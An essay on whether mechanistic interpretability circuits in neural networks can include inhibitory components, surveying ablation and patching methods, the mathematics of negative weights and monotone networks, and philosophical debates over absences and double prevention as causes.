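# Whether circuit-level mechanistic explanations of neural networks can include inhibitory components

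## Circuits, ablation and mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained neural network do and how they together turn an input into an output. Researchers often explain a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, by finding a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out the behaviour. The easiest components to describe pass information forward or raise the score of the right answer. Others lower the activity of other components or the score of an answer, and some outputs depend on a component staying inactive or on something missing from the input. Whether a circuit explanation can include such cases, and whether it is complete without them, depends on what counts as a circuit, how researchers determine experimentally which components belong to one, and what a mechanistic explanation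 has to contain.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined it in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an image classifier. They count four current uses of the term. The narrowest requires a causal claim about what happens between a network's input and its output, while the looser uses cover almost any work on a model's internals, or any work by a particular community. The question about inhibition matters mainly for the narrow use, since a researcher who only describes activations has not yet made a causal claim.

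### The parts of a transformer

Much of the experimental work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a residual stream at each token's position, a running sum that passes through all the layers. The stream starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the token is first converted into. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

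Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. A head can read from the stream at an earlier token and write an altered form of what it read into the stream at a later one. Which positions a head reads from is separate from what it copies. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer consists of neurons and works on each position by itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

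GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model used in much circuit research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. If x is the stream entering an attention layer, the stream leaving it is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x), where each h is the output of one head. Because the heads' outputs are added together, researchers can estimate how much a single head adds to or subtracts from a given logit. The estimate is approximate because the model applies a normalisation step just before the unembedding.

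### Two senses of "circuit"

The word "circuit" has changed its meaning since 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. They used "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the image such as a curve or a floppy ear. When a neuron fires, it excites later neurons through positive weights and inhibits them through negative ones. For example, a neuron that detects curves at a particular angle receives positive weights from simpler detectors of curves at similar angles, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors of curves facing the opposite way. Including inhibition in a circuit of this kind needs no special argument, because it is visible in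 the signs of the weights.

Two years later, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a coarser notion of a circuit, a difference they note themselves. They treat the whole model as a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation, such as heads, neurons and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour, and theirs is made of attention heads. An edge between two heads records that the output of one affects the other, but it has no sign. Researchers need a further experiment to learn whether the effect is to raise or lower something, and they also need an experiment to decide whether a head belongs in the circuit at all.

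Heads and neurons are imperfect units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, so a head that suppresses an answer in one context may have a quite different effect in another. Partly for this reason, researchers now often train sparse dictionaries, which re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Some circuits therefore consist of heads and others of learned features, and "component" can mean either.

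### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit behind one narrow skill. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". A model can do this by finding all the names so far, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

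Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The circuit they found has 26 heads, including a few that lower the logit of the right name.

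In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust logit difference more than the alternatives, partly because it ignores anything that raises the logits of both names equally. But the difference grows by the same amount whether the logit for "Mary" rises or the logit for "John" falls. They imagine a component that always subtracts one from the logit of any repeated name. It would score +1 in favour of "Mary" without changing the logit for "Mary". A component that suppresses the wrong answer can therefore look exactly like one that promotes the right answer, so they advise checking the individual logits as well.

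### Replacing a component's activation

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and observing how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value, and three choices are common.

The simplest value to substitute for a component's activation is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the activation's usual level as a constant offset, and zero ablation gave noisy results in their experiments. They instead used the component's average activation over a reference set of sentences. This mean ablation erases what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a head outputs a name, for example, its mean still indicates that the output is a name, but not which one. Averaging over the task's own sentences would preserve the fact that one name is repeated,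 which the model needs to do the task, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

The remaining option is to use the value the same component takes on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the usual argument that zeros and averages push a model into states too far from any that could really occur, whereas a value from another input is at least one the component has actually taken.

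Copying values between runs in this way is called activation patching, and it can go in two directions. Both use a clean input, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to see which replacements break the behaviour. This tests whether a component's value is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which replacements restore the behaviour, which tests whether a component's value is sufficient to bring it back.

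Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, and illustrate this with two toy circuits. In the first, component C gives the right output only if A and B both have their clean values. Noising either A or B alone breaks the output, so noising finds all three components. Denoising either one alone does not restore the output, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. In the second circuit, a clean value from either A or B is enough. Denoising then finds all three components, while noising finds only C, because when only one of A and B is corrupted, the other suffices. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss most of a circuit.

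Denoising can also restore a model's answer without revealing every component that contributes to it. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the neuron's clean value already carries the effect of everything upstream. It would be wrong to conclude that the head does nothing.

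Patching also traces only the difference between the two inputs. If the clean sentence is a question about which country Angela Merkel leads and the corrupted one is the same question about Joe Biden, patching finds components that distinguish the two politicians but misses those that would respond to any political leader. It also misses a suppressor that has the same value in both runs, because replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing. To isolate more specific effects, researchers use path patching, which lets a replacement affect only one chosen downstream target. Path patching can distinguish a component that only relays a signal from one that takes the signal as input and boosts or cancels it.

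### When a circuit counts as found

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a candidate circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model. They check this by ablating everything outside the circuit and comparing logit differences. A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no components irrelevant to the task.

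"Interpretability in the Wild" explains the need for completeness with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough. A candidate explanation containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the mechanism. Removing the same components from both the candidate and the model shows what is missing. If the researcher removes the circuit they found, the candidate has nothing left, while the model still works using the other copy. The test for minimality also involves removing other components. Removing one copy has no effect while the other is running, so the test is whether a component makes a difference once some suitable set of other components is gone.

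A head that consistently lowers the score of the right name is active during the task and affects its result, but it is less clear whether the model "uses" it "for the task". Wang and colleagues include such heads in their circuit, though the definition of completeness does not by itself settle whether they belong there. Recent accounts of good evidence leave the same difficulty. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, the case for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. These criteria suit components that help, but give no guidance on whether to include a component whose ablation improves the behaviour.

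### Mechanisms in philosophy and in interpretability

Philosophers of science often called the new mechanists have worked out what it means to explain something by its mechanism. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, activities are what they do, and an explanation needs both. Pneumonia, they say, is cured by what penicillin does, not by the penicillin itself. Their main example is the channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. A spreading change in voltage repels positively charged parts of the channel protein, these parts rotate, a pore opens, and sodium ions flow in. On their account, if a scientist draws an arrow from one stage to the next but cannot name the activity it stands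 for, the explanation is unfinished.

The definition is one of the three that philosophers cite most, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, and mechanists have mostly declined to turn any of them into strict necessary and sufficient conditions. They also disagree about causation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some ground it in activities or physical contact, and others in difference-making, where a cause is whatever would have changed the effect had it been different. Ablation fits the difference-making view most directly, because it shows that the output depends on a component but not what activity the dependence works through.

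Several writers have applied the account to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions and assigning each to a part. Their case study is the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Olah's group worked out the circuit and then set the weights of an artificial copy by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, agree that the field seeks mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense, but doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. They think the best division depends on the researcher's purpose. If they are right, whether a suppressor belongs in the explanation may also depend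 on that purpose.

The most demanding definition comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An explanation counts as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level: it concerns the network itself, not the software built around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities and not to convenient fictions that merely help with prediction.
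- It is causal-mechanistic, and so follows the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so that evidence could count against it.

They also say that a good explanation should match the model's intermediate activations layer by layer, as well as its outputs, which is more than faithfulness in Wang and colleagues' sense requires.

These requirements have different implications for inhibition. Suppose one component raises a score and another cancels the rise. An explanation that omits both gets the output right but the intermediate activations wrong, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard gives a reason to include the pair. The requirement that entities be real is harder to meet when the output depends on a component that did nothing or a word that was absent, and some philosophers doubt that absences can belong to a mechanism.

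The question about inhibition therefore has three parts. The first is whether a circuit explanation must include inhibition or may treat suppressors as background. The second is whether the available methods can find it. Suppose that C is active only when A is active and B is not, and that B is inactive on the clean input. Setting B to zero changes nothing, but patching in its value from an input that activates it switches C off, so two standard experiments lead to opposite conclusions about whether B matters. The third is how to describe the experimental results, so that an explanation can include the output's dependence on B's inactivity without counting that inactivity as one of the network's parts.

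## What inhibition is in a neural network and when it is unavoidable

Researchers use "inhibition" to mean at least five different things in a neural network. Several of them occur together in the simplest circuits, so readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

### Five things called inhibitory

A negative weight is a network parameter that multiplies one neuron's activation by a negative number before adding it to the input of another. The early circuit work on InceptionV1 found many negative weights that seemed to have a clear function, including those between detectors of oppositely facing curves. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. One pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored one to heads facing right, and at each step the two pathways inhibit each other. A later neuron takes positive input from both, so it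 responds to a head facing either way. The same network has neurons that respond to black-and-white images, and nearly all of their large weights are negative weights from colour detectors.

A suppressor is a component whose activity lowers another component's activity or an output's score. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for such neurons in 12 language models by comparing the direction each neuron reads from the residual stream with the direction it writes back. Suppose the stream favours "review" as the next word. A neuron that detects this direction and writes its opposite makes "review" less likely. They call this a depletion neuron, and one that writes the same direction again an enrichment neuron. Enrichment dominates in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, while later layers tend more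 towards depletion. Because the classification uses only the weights, it shows what a neuron would do when active, but not how much the model's output depends on it.

A negative component is one whose removal raises the score on the task under study. For example, an attention head that lowers the logit of the correct name in the indirect object task is negative if removing it increases the logit difference.

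A silent component exists but is inactive on the current input. For example, the detector for right-facing dog heads is silent on a picture of an empty beach.

The last of the five is encoded absence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) says that a neuron encodes a concept's absence when f(x, 1) < f(x, 0), where f(x, 1) is the neuron's activation when input x contains the concept and f(x, 0) is its activation when x lacks the concept but is otherwise the same. The paper gives the example of fruit fly neurons that are excited by rightward motion and inhibited by leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the inhibition helps the fly distinguish it from something that is only moving right. The paper also reports experiments in which many neurons in image classifiers encode absences.

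These five things can occur separately. Whether a component is a suppressor depends on what it does to its target, and a suppressor can help with a task. The two dog-head pathways help by sharpening the contrast between left and right, and so does a head that lowers the logit of the wrong name in the indirect object task. A negative component can also hurt performance without suppressing anything. If a head raises the logit of "John" when the right answer is "Mary", removing it improves the score, even though it has lowered no logit and switched off no other component. The same head would help on sentences where "John" is the right answer, so whether a component is negative depends on the task and the metric.

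A component may also be silent without being inhibited. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A neuron that nothing has excited, with a total input of −0.1, and a strongly inhibited neuron, with a total input of −50, both output zero. Hesse and colleagues point out that methods which look only at activations after the ReLU cannot distinguish these cases. Because of this asymmetry between positive and negative inputs, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that the standard interpretability tools do not suit inhibition as they stand. They propose studying images that excite and inhibit a feature at once, because inhibition visibly changes the output only when there is excitation to cancel.

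### Why a weight's sign settles little

*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a conference abstract on vision models, reports that about half the weights in a typical deep network are negative. It argues that an explanation of a rabbit detector as a combination of leg, ear and eye detectors is incomplete because it leaves out inhibition. That may well be right, but the share of negative weights is weak evidence for it. Networks usually start with random weights spread evenly around zero, so about half are negative before training begins.

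The sign of a weight can also be a matter of convention. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = ax and contributes bh = abx to the output. Replacing a with −a and b with −b flips the unit's value to −h but leaves its contribution unchanged, because (−a)(−b)x = abx. If a and b were both positive, both weights are now negative. If only b was negative, the negative sign has moved from the outgoing connection to the incoming one. Only the sign of the product ab is independent of the convention. The sign of any direction in a linear part of a network, such as the vector that an attention head carries from one position to another, is a matter of convention in the same way.

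A nonlinearity can remove this freedom to flip signs. If the hidden unit applies an activation function σ, flipping the weights on both sides turns bσ(ax) into −bσ(−ax), which may be a different function. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove more generally that two adjacent layers with no positive weights and σ between them are equivalent to two layers with no negative weights and σ′(x) = −σ(−x) between them. For tanh, an S-shaped function that is symmetric about zero, σ′ and σ are identical, so the flip changes nothing. For ReLU they differ. Given an input of 3, σ outputs 3 and σ′ outputs 0. Because a ReLU neuron's output is always zero or positive, a negative weight leading out of it can lower the next neuron's total input but never raise it.

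The sign of a single weight does not determine its effect on the output. If A inhibits B and B inhibits C, more activity in A can increase activity in C, which neuroscientists call disinhibition. Sartor and colleagues give an extreme example, a network with an even number of layers in which every weight is zero or negative. If its activation functions never decrease, its output never decreases when an input rises, because the negative signs cancel in pairs.

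Negative weights can also cap an output, which has little to do with inhibition in the ordinary sense. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights can compute only convex functions, and a convex function that has started to rise cannot level off. With two negative weights, a network can compute 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. This function never falls as x rises, so x does not inhibit the output at any point.

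In current language models, the sign of a neuron's effect is often ambiguous. Many use gated neurons, which compute two numbers from the residual stream, apply a function called Swish to the first, and multiply the result by the second. Because the second number can be negative, the same neuron adds its output vector to the stream in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Flipping the signs of both the second number's weight vector and the output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. Gerstner and Schütze therefore classify neurons mainly by whether these two vectors point in similar or opposite directions, which stays the same under the flip. Swish also dips slightly below zero for slightly negative inputs, and in that range some depletion neurons, which normally weaken a direction in the stream, strengthen it instead.

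Even a negative weight whose sign is fixed may not usefully stand for "not". Networks often represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which researchers call superposition. In InceptionV1, for instance, Olah and colleagues found a car feature spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, and Hamblin and colleagues caution that some inhibition may only cancel this interference. A negative weight from a dog neuron to a car detector could just be removing a stray signal, in which case it wouldn't be evidence that the network treats the absence of dogs as a sign of a car.

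### A gate for "x and not y"

Inhibition can have a logical meaning even in a single neuron. Let x and y each be 1 if some feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the neuron's output be z = ReLU(x − 2y).

| x | y | x − 2y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron is active only when x is present and y is absent, so it computes "x and not y". A weight of −1 on y would give the same four outputs, but with a weight of −2, y cancels x completely even when y is at half strength.

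All five senses of inhibition apply to this gate, but on different inputs. The weight of −2 is negative whatever the input. The component supplying y is a suppressor when x and y are both 1, because z would otherwise be 1. When only y is 1, it lowers the neuron's total input from 0 to −2 but doesn't change z. When y is 0, the component is silent, including in the one case where the gate is active. The gate encodes the absence of y only when x is present, which is why the definition by Hesse and colleagues refers to a particular input. The component for y is a negative component if the task rewards a high z whenever x is present, but not if the task is to distinguish x alone from x and y together.

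The gate also needs a positive input to make it active when y is absent, which Hesse and colleagues call a positive potential. A negative weight alone can only lower a ReLU neuron's input, so ReLU(−2y) is 0 for both values of y. Here the positive potential comes from x, but it can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a bias, a constant that the neuron adds to its input. With a bias of 1, ReLU(1 − y) computes "not y".

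### Why non-negative weights are not enough

A feedforward network cannot compute this gate if all its weights are non-negative and all its activation functions are non-decreasing, meaning that a larger input never produces a smaller output. The biases may have any sign. In the proof, u ≤ v means that no entry in the list of numbers u is larger than the corresponding entry in the list v.

1. Consider one layer with a weight matrix W and biases b, and suppose that u ≤ v. The difference between the layer's results for the two inputs is (Wv + b) − (Wu + b) = W(v − u). No entry of W or of v − u is negative, so no entry of their product is negative either. Therefore Wu + b ≤ Wv + b.
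2. Applying a non-decreasing function to every entry preserves this order.
3. The network only alternates these two operations, so it preserves the order from beginning to end. If F is the function it computes, u ≤ v implies F(u) ≤ F(v).

Going from x = 1, y = 0 to x = 1, y = 1 raises y and leaves x unchanged, so the network's output cannot fall. The gate's output, however, has to fall from 1 to 0. The network cannot compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, for the same reason. Nor can it approximate either function with an error below ½ on both input pairs, because its output would have to fall from above ½ to below ½.

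Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022) published this argument for exclusive-or in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, and the result for "x and not y" follows from the same theorem. They prove that networks without negative weights lack the property established by the universal approximation theorem, which is that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

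They also describe which classification problems a network with only non-negative weights cannot solve. If its two inputs, x and y, are the axes of a plane, the boundary between its two classes cannot slope upwards, so the network cannot learn to tell whether y is larger than x. The boundary cannot be a closed shape such as a circle, because a point moving steadily to the right would enter the circle and then leave it, and the output would have to change and then change back. A class also cannot consist of two separate regions, as in exclusive-or, where each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. Adding layers allows more complicated boundaries but removes none of these limits. Wang, Powell and colleagues extend the results to convolutional networks, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several activations) and connections that skip layers, because these also preserve order.

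Their question was about brains as much as artificial networks, and they do not claim that a nervous system without inhibition would be useless. Cnidarian jellyfish have only excitatory connections between their neurons, but they can swim slowly while feeding and contract fast and hard to escape when struck, by changing how the channels in their nerve cells respond to voltage. The theorem limits which functions a system without inhibition can represent, provided its neurons have non-decreasing activation functions, but it does not cover what a network will learn.

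A network needs very few negative weights to escape these limits. Exclusive-or equals x + y − 2·ReLU(x + y − 1), in which the only negative weight is the −2. *On the Universal Representation Property of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for networks whose neurons communicate by discrete pulses. Such networks need at least two negative weights to represent every target, and when there is one input neuron, the number that suffices grows only logarithmically with the number of outputs. The need to represent more functions therefore explains why a trained network has some negative weights, but not why it has so many.

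The theorem also does not determine which component does the inhibiting. On 0/1 inputs, "x and not y" can be computed as either ReLU(x − 2y) or x − ReLU(x + y − 1). In the first network, y's own component suppresses the output. In the second, y has a positive connection to a hidden neuron that is active only when x and y are both present, and this neuron suppresses the output. Under the theorem's assumptions, a correct circuit for this behaviour has to include an inhibitory step, but locating it requires looking inside the particular network.

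### Changing the input or the activation function

The proof depends on how the input represents information. Suppose the network also receives "not y" as a separate input n, equal to 1 − y. Then ReLU(x + n − 1) computes the gate with positive weights only. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares inputs where some entries rise and none falls, and here n falls whenever y rises. Computer scientists use the same arrangement in monotone Boolean circuits, which allow negation at the inputs but nowhere inside (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026, *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*). Real data sometimes comes in this form. For example, a table of patient records might have one column for the presence of a symptom and another for its absence.

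At each position, the input to a language model is equivalent to a list with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Replacing one token with another raises one entry and lowers another, so the theorem never applies to two different texts of the same length. Sartor and colleagues prove that networks with non-negative weights and suitable activation functions can match any order-preserving function on any finite set of points. Since no two texts of the same length are ordered, every function of them counts as order-preserving, and a large enough network of this kind could in principle compute it. The theorem is more informative about the later stages of a model, where a component may receive features that can be present or absent independently of one another.

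Some experimental evidence suggests that inhibition can shift between parts of a transformer. Cooper and colleagues took T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters, and replaced its MLP layers with versions that preserve order along directions fixed in advance. They left the attention layers unconstrained because they considered attention better suited to negation and contrast. The model's summaries became only slightly worse, while the success rate of inputs designed to spoil them fell from about 69% to 19%. The experiment tested one small model, and the constraint covers only the chosen directions. Still, the result suggests that a transformer either doesn't need much of the cancellation its MLP layers normally perform or can perform it elsewhere.

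The assumption that activation functions never decrease is also false for many current models. Swish is about −0.01 at −6 and about −0.28 at −1.3, so between these two points a larger input gives a smaller output. A network can use this dip to inhibit with positive weights. In ReLU(x + 4·Swish(4.7y − 6)), for example, only the bias of −6 is negative. When y goes from 0 to 1, the hidden neuron moves into the dip and its contribution falls by about 1, enough to cancel x. The output is about 0.94 when only x is present and 0 in the other three cases, so the network very nearly computes the gate. This example doesn't show whether training produces such an arrangement, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which treating Swish as a kind of ReLU would be a mistake.

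### Competition without an inhibitor

Transformers contain two further operations that the extensions by Wang, Powell and colleagues do not cover, and both can make one component's rise another's fall. One is the softmax function inside each attention head. The head gives every position it can read from a score s, and softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

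Two positions with equal scores each have a weight of ½. Raising the second score by 1.1 changes the weights to about ¼ and ¾. The head now copies half as much from the first position, although that position's score is the same and no negative weight connects the two. In general, a small rise in sⱼ lowers aᵢ at a rate of aᵢ × aⱼ, so the effect is strongest when both positions already receive a lot of attention. The softmax at the end of the model has the same effect on tokens, so a component that only raises the logit of "Mary" also reduces the probability of "John".

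The other operation is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a set of activations from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. For example, activations of 2, 0 and 1 become about 1.22, −1.22 and 0. If the third activation rises from 1 to 4, the normalised values become 0, −1.22 and 1.22, so the change in the third activation lowers the first from 1.22 to 0. This happens partly because subtracting an average is equivalent to giving every activation a small negative weight to every other one. These negative weights are part of the network's design, so a researcher who inspects only the learned weights will not see them.

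Normalisation can help compute the functions in the proof. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (2024) shows that a network made of linear layers and layer normalisation, with no other nonlinearity, can classify exclusive-or. However, the linear layers can have negative weights, so this does not show that normalisation can replace negative weights. Hesse and colleagues describe the closest thing to a replacement. In their mechanism, the neuron that detects y has positive connections to every neuron in the next layer except one, and that layer's activations are normalised. When y appears, its detector raises the activations of the neurons it connects to, and normalisation then lowers the activation of the remaining neuron. That neuron therefore encodes the absence of y without a negative connection from y's detector.

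In such a case, a circuit diagram drawn from the trained weights would show only excitation, and no connection between y's detector and the neuron it inhibits. Ablating the detector could still reveal the dependence if the network then recomputes the normalisation. If the experimenter holds the normalisation at its original value, the neuron's activation will not change.

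## The objection that absences cannot belong to a mechanism

When the gate for "x and not y" is active, the component for y is inactive. An obvious explanation of the gate's output is that x excites the gate and y does not inhibit it. Some philosophers would accept the part about x but reject the part about y, because they think an absence of activity is not a thing and cannot do anything. They developed this objection for causation in general and for biology, where one molecule often acts by disabling another, much as one component of a network can switch another off.

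### The argument and where its premises come from

Mebius (2014), in *A weakened mechanism is still a mechanism*, states the objection in order to answer it. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A mechanism consists of entities and activities, organised so that they produce a phenomenon.
2. Activities produce their effects through a physical connection, such as a transfer of energy or force.
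3. An absence has no physical connection to anything.
4. Therefore an absence produces nothing and is not part of a mechanism.

The objection's first premise is Machamer and colleagues' definition of a mechanism, which requires an activity at every step. An absence at any step therefore seems to break what they call "productive continuity".

Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* gives the most exact version of the second premise. In Dowe's theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum. A causal interaction happens where two such paths cross and the objects exchange some of that quantity. A rock thrown through a window carries momentum from the throw to the glass, so the throw causes the window to break. If nobody throws a rock, the window stays whole, but no process connects the missing throw to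 the intact window, so Dowe concludes that the missing throw causes nothing.

To support the third premise, Mebius quotes Jonathan Schaffer's example of a gardener who does not water the flowers. The flowers wilt, but no energy or momentum flows to them from the gardener's inaction. Absences, in Schaffer's phrase, "impart no 'oomph'". But Schaffer does not accept the conclusion. He argues in *Causation by Disconnection* that some causes have no physical connection to their effects, so the gardener example counts against the second premise rather than against absences as causes.

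None of the philosophers who supply the premises clearly holds all of them. Machamer and colleagues say that some interactions in physics may consist only of exchanges of conserved quantities, but that what biologists know about production goes beyond such exchanges. In their main example, they also list "the presence or absence" of drugs that activate or block a sodium channel among the factors that matter to whether the channel works. Mebius therefore reads a stricter idea of production into their account than they state.

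Dowe does hold the second and third premises, but calls the gardener's case quasi-causation. The absence of A quasi-causes B if something else, x, caused B, and A would have prevented B by interacting with x. The flowers wilt because they lose water to the air, and watering them would have counteracted the loss. By this definition y's silence quasi-causes the gate's output, since x excites the gate and activity from y would have prevented the output. Dowe grants that quasi-causes can appear in explanations and serve as evidence, and thinks their difference from real causes matters only in metaphysics. So even if Dowe is right about causation, it does not follow that a mechanistic explanation must leave absences out.

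### A repressor and an ion

The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, tests the second premise against the standard model of this process, the lac operon model. Three genes code for the enzymes. A nearby stretch of DNA called the operator controls whether RNA polymerase, which transcribes genes, can reach them. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the operator and prevents transcription. When lactose is present, the cell turns some of it into allolactose, which binds to the repressor and inactivates it, so transcription goes ahead.

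Allolactose never acts on the genes. It prevents the repressor from preventing transcription. Philosophers call this pattern double prevention, and disinhibition is an example of it. Woodward considers several accounts of what production could be and finds that none covers the relation between allolactose and the enzymes:

- No energy obviously passes from one to the other.
- Machamer and colleagues list four basic kinds of activity in molecular biology: geometrico-mechanical, electro-chemical, energetic and electro-magnetic. The list may fit each single step, but the relation as a whole belongs to none of the four.
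- The relation is too local, and has too many exceptions, to be a law of nature.

A defender of production might reply that if each step in a chain is productive, the whole chain is too. Woodward answers that causation is not transitive, since A can cause B and B can cause C without A causing C. The chain is also incomplete here. Once allolactose has inactivated the repressor, the repressor does nothing to the operator, so no activity links "the repressor is inactive" to "transcription proceeds".

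Woodward proposes that X produces Y if the relation continues to hold under at least some interventions on X. An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Barometer readings fall before storms, but if someone set the dial with a random number generator, the storms would no longer follow the readings. Adding or removing lactose does change whether the bacterium makes the enzymes.

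The lac operon is good evidence against the strict form of the second premise, because a definition that excludes it excludes a textbook mechanism. It is weaker evidence that absences are causes, because allolactose and the enzymes are both present and Woodward's criterion connects them directly. One could accept that allolactose causes enzyme production without listing "the repressor's not being bound" as an intermediate cause.

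In Mebius's example, the absence itself has a causal role. The NMDA receptor is a channel in the membrane of a nerve cell, and a magnesium ion blocks it. When the ion leaves, calcium flows into the cell and sets off changes that strengthen its connection with another cell, a process thought to underlie memory. Mebius calls the absence of magnesium "an intermediate cause" of the calcium's entry, although the magnesium and calcium ions do not interact.

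However, a defender of production can describe every event in this case without naming an absence. A rise in the cell's voltage repels the magnesium ion out of the channel. Calcium then moves inwards because there is much more of it outside the cell and the inside is more negative. But to explain why calcium enters now and did not enter a moment earlier, when the same forces were already acting on it, the defender has to mention that the magnesium has gone.

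*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow 2023) describes several of Schaffer's examples in which causation is harder to deny. In a cocked gun, a catch called the sear holds back a spring. Pulling the trigger only moves the sear out of the way, and the spring then uncoils and drives a striker into the cartridge, firing the gun. A bullet through the heart likewise kills by stopping the heart from keeping the brain supplied with oxygen. If double prevention is never causation, pulling a trigger does not cause a gun to fire, and shooting people in the heart does not cause their deaths.

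Dowe accepts consequences of this kind. Holding someone's head under water prevents them from getting oxygen, so on Dowe's account it only quasi-causes the drowning. Dowe explains the intuition that it is a real cause by saying that people often cannot tell causes from quasi-causes and have little practical reason to try. That may explain the intuition, but if so many familiar causes are quasi-causes, biologists have to include quasi-causes in their mechanisms to explain how anything works, which makes the objection less damaging for biology.

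### Production and dependence

Ned Hall responds to such cases by saying that people use two concepts of causation. One is dependence, which corresponds closely to difference-making. The other is production, in which the cause brings about the effect through a connecting process. The wilting depends on the gardener's inaction, but the loss of water produces the wilting. Woodward (2011) reports in *Mechanisms revisited* that Hall considers production more fundamental. If Hall is right that there are two concepts, the objection also requires the assumption that only production can link the parts of a mechanism.

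Woodward argues that production alone would not be enough. Suppose a billiard player chalks a cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into a pocket. A little chalk travels from the cue to the cue ball and on to the eight ball, so a continuous physical process connects the chalk to the eight ball's fall, but the chalk makes no difference to whether the ball falls. Picking out the part of the process that matters requires knowing what would have happened if the strike had been different.

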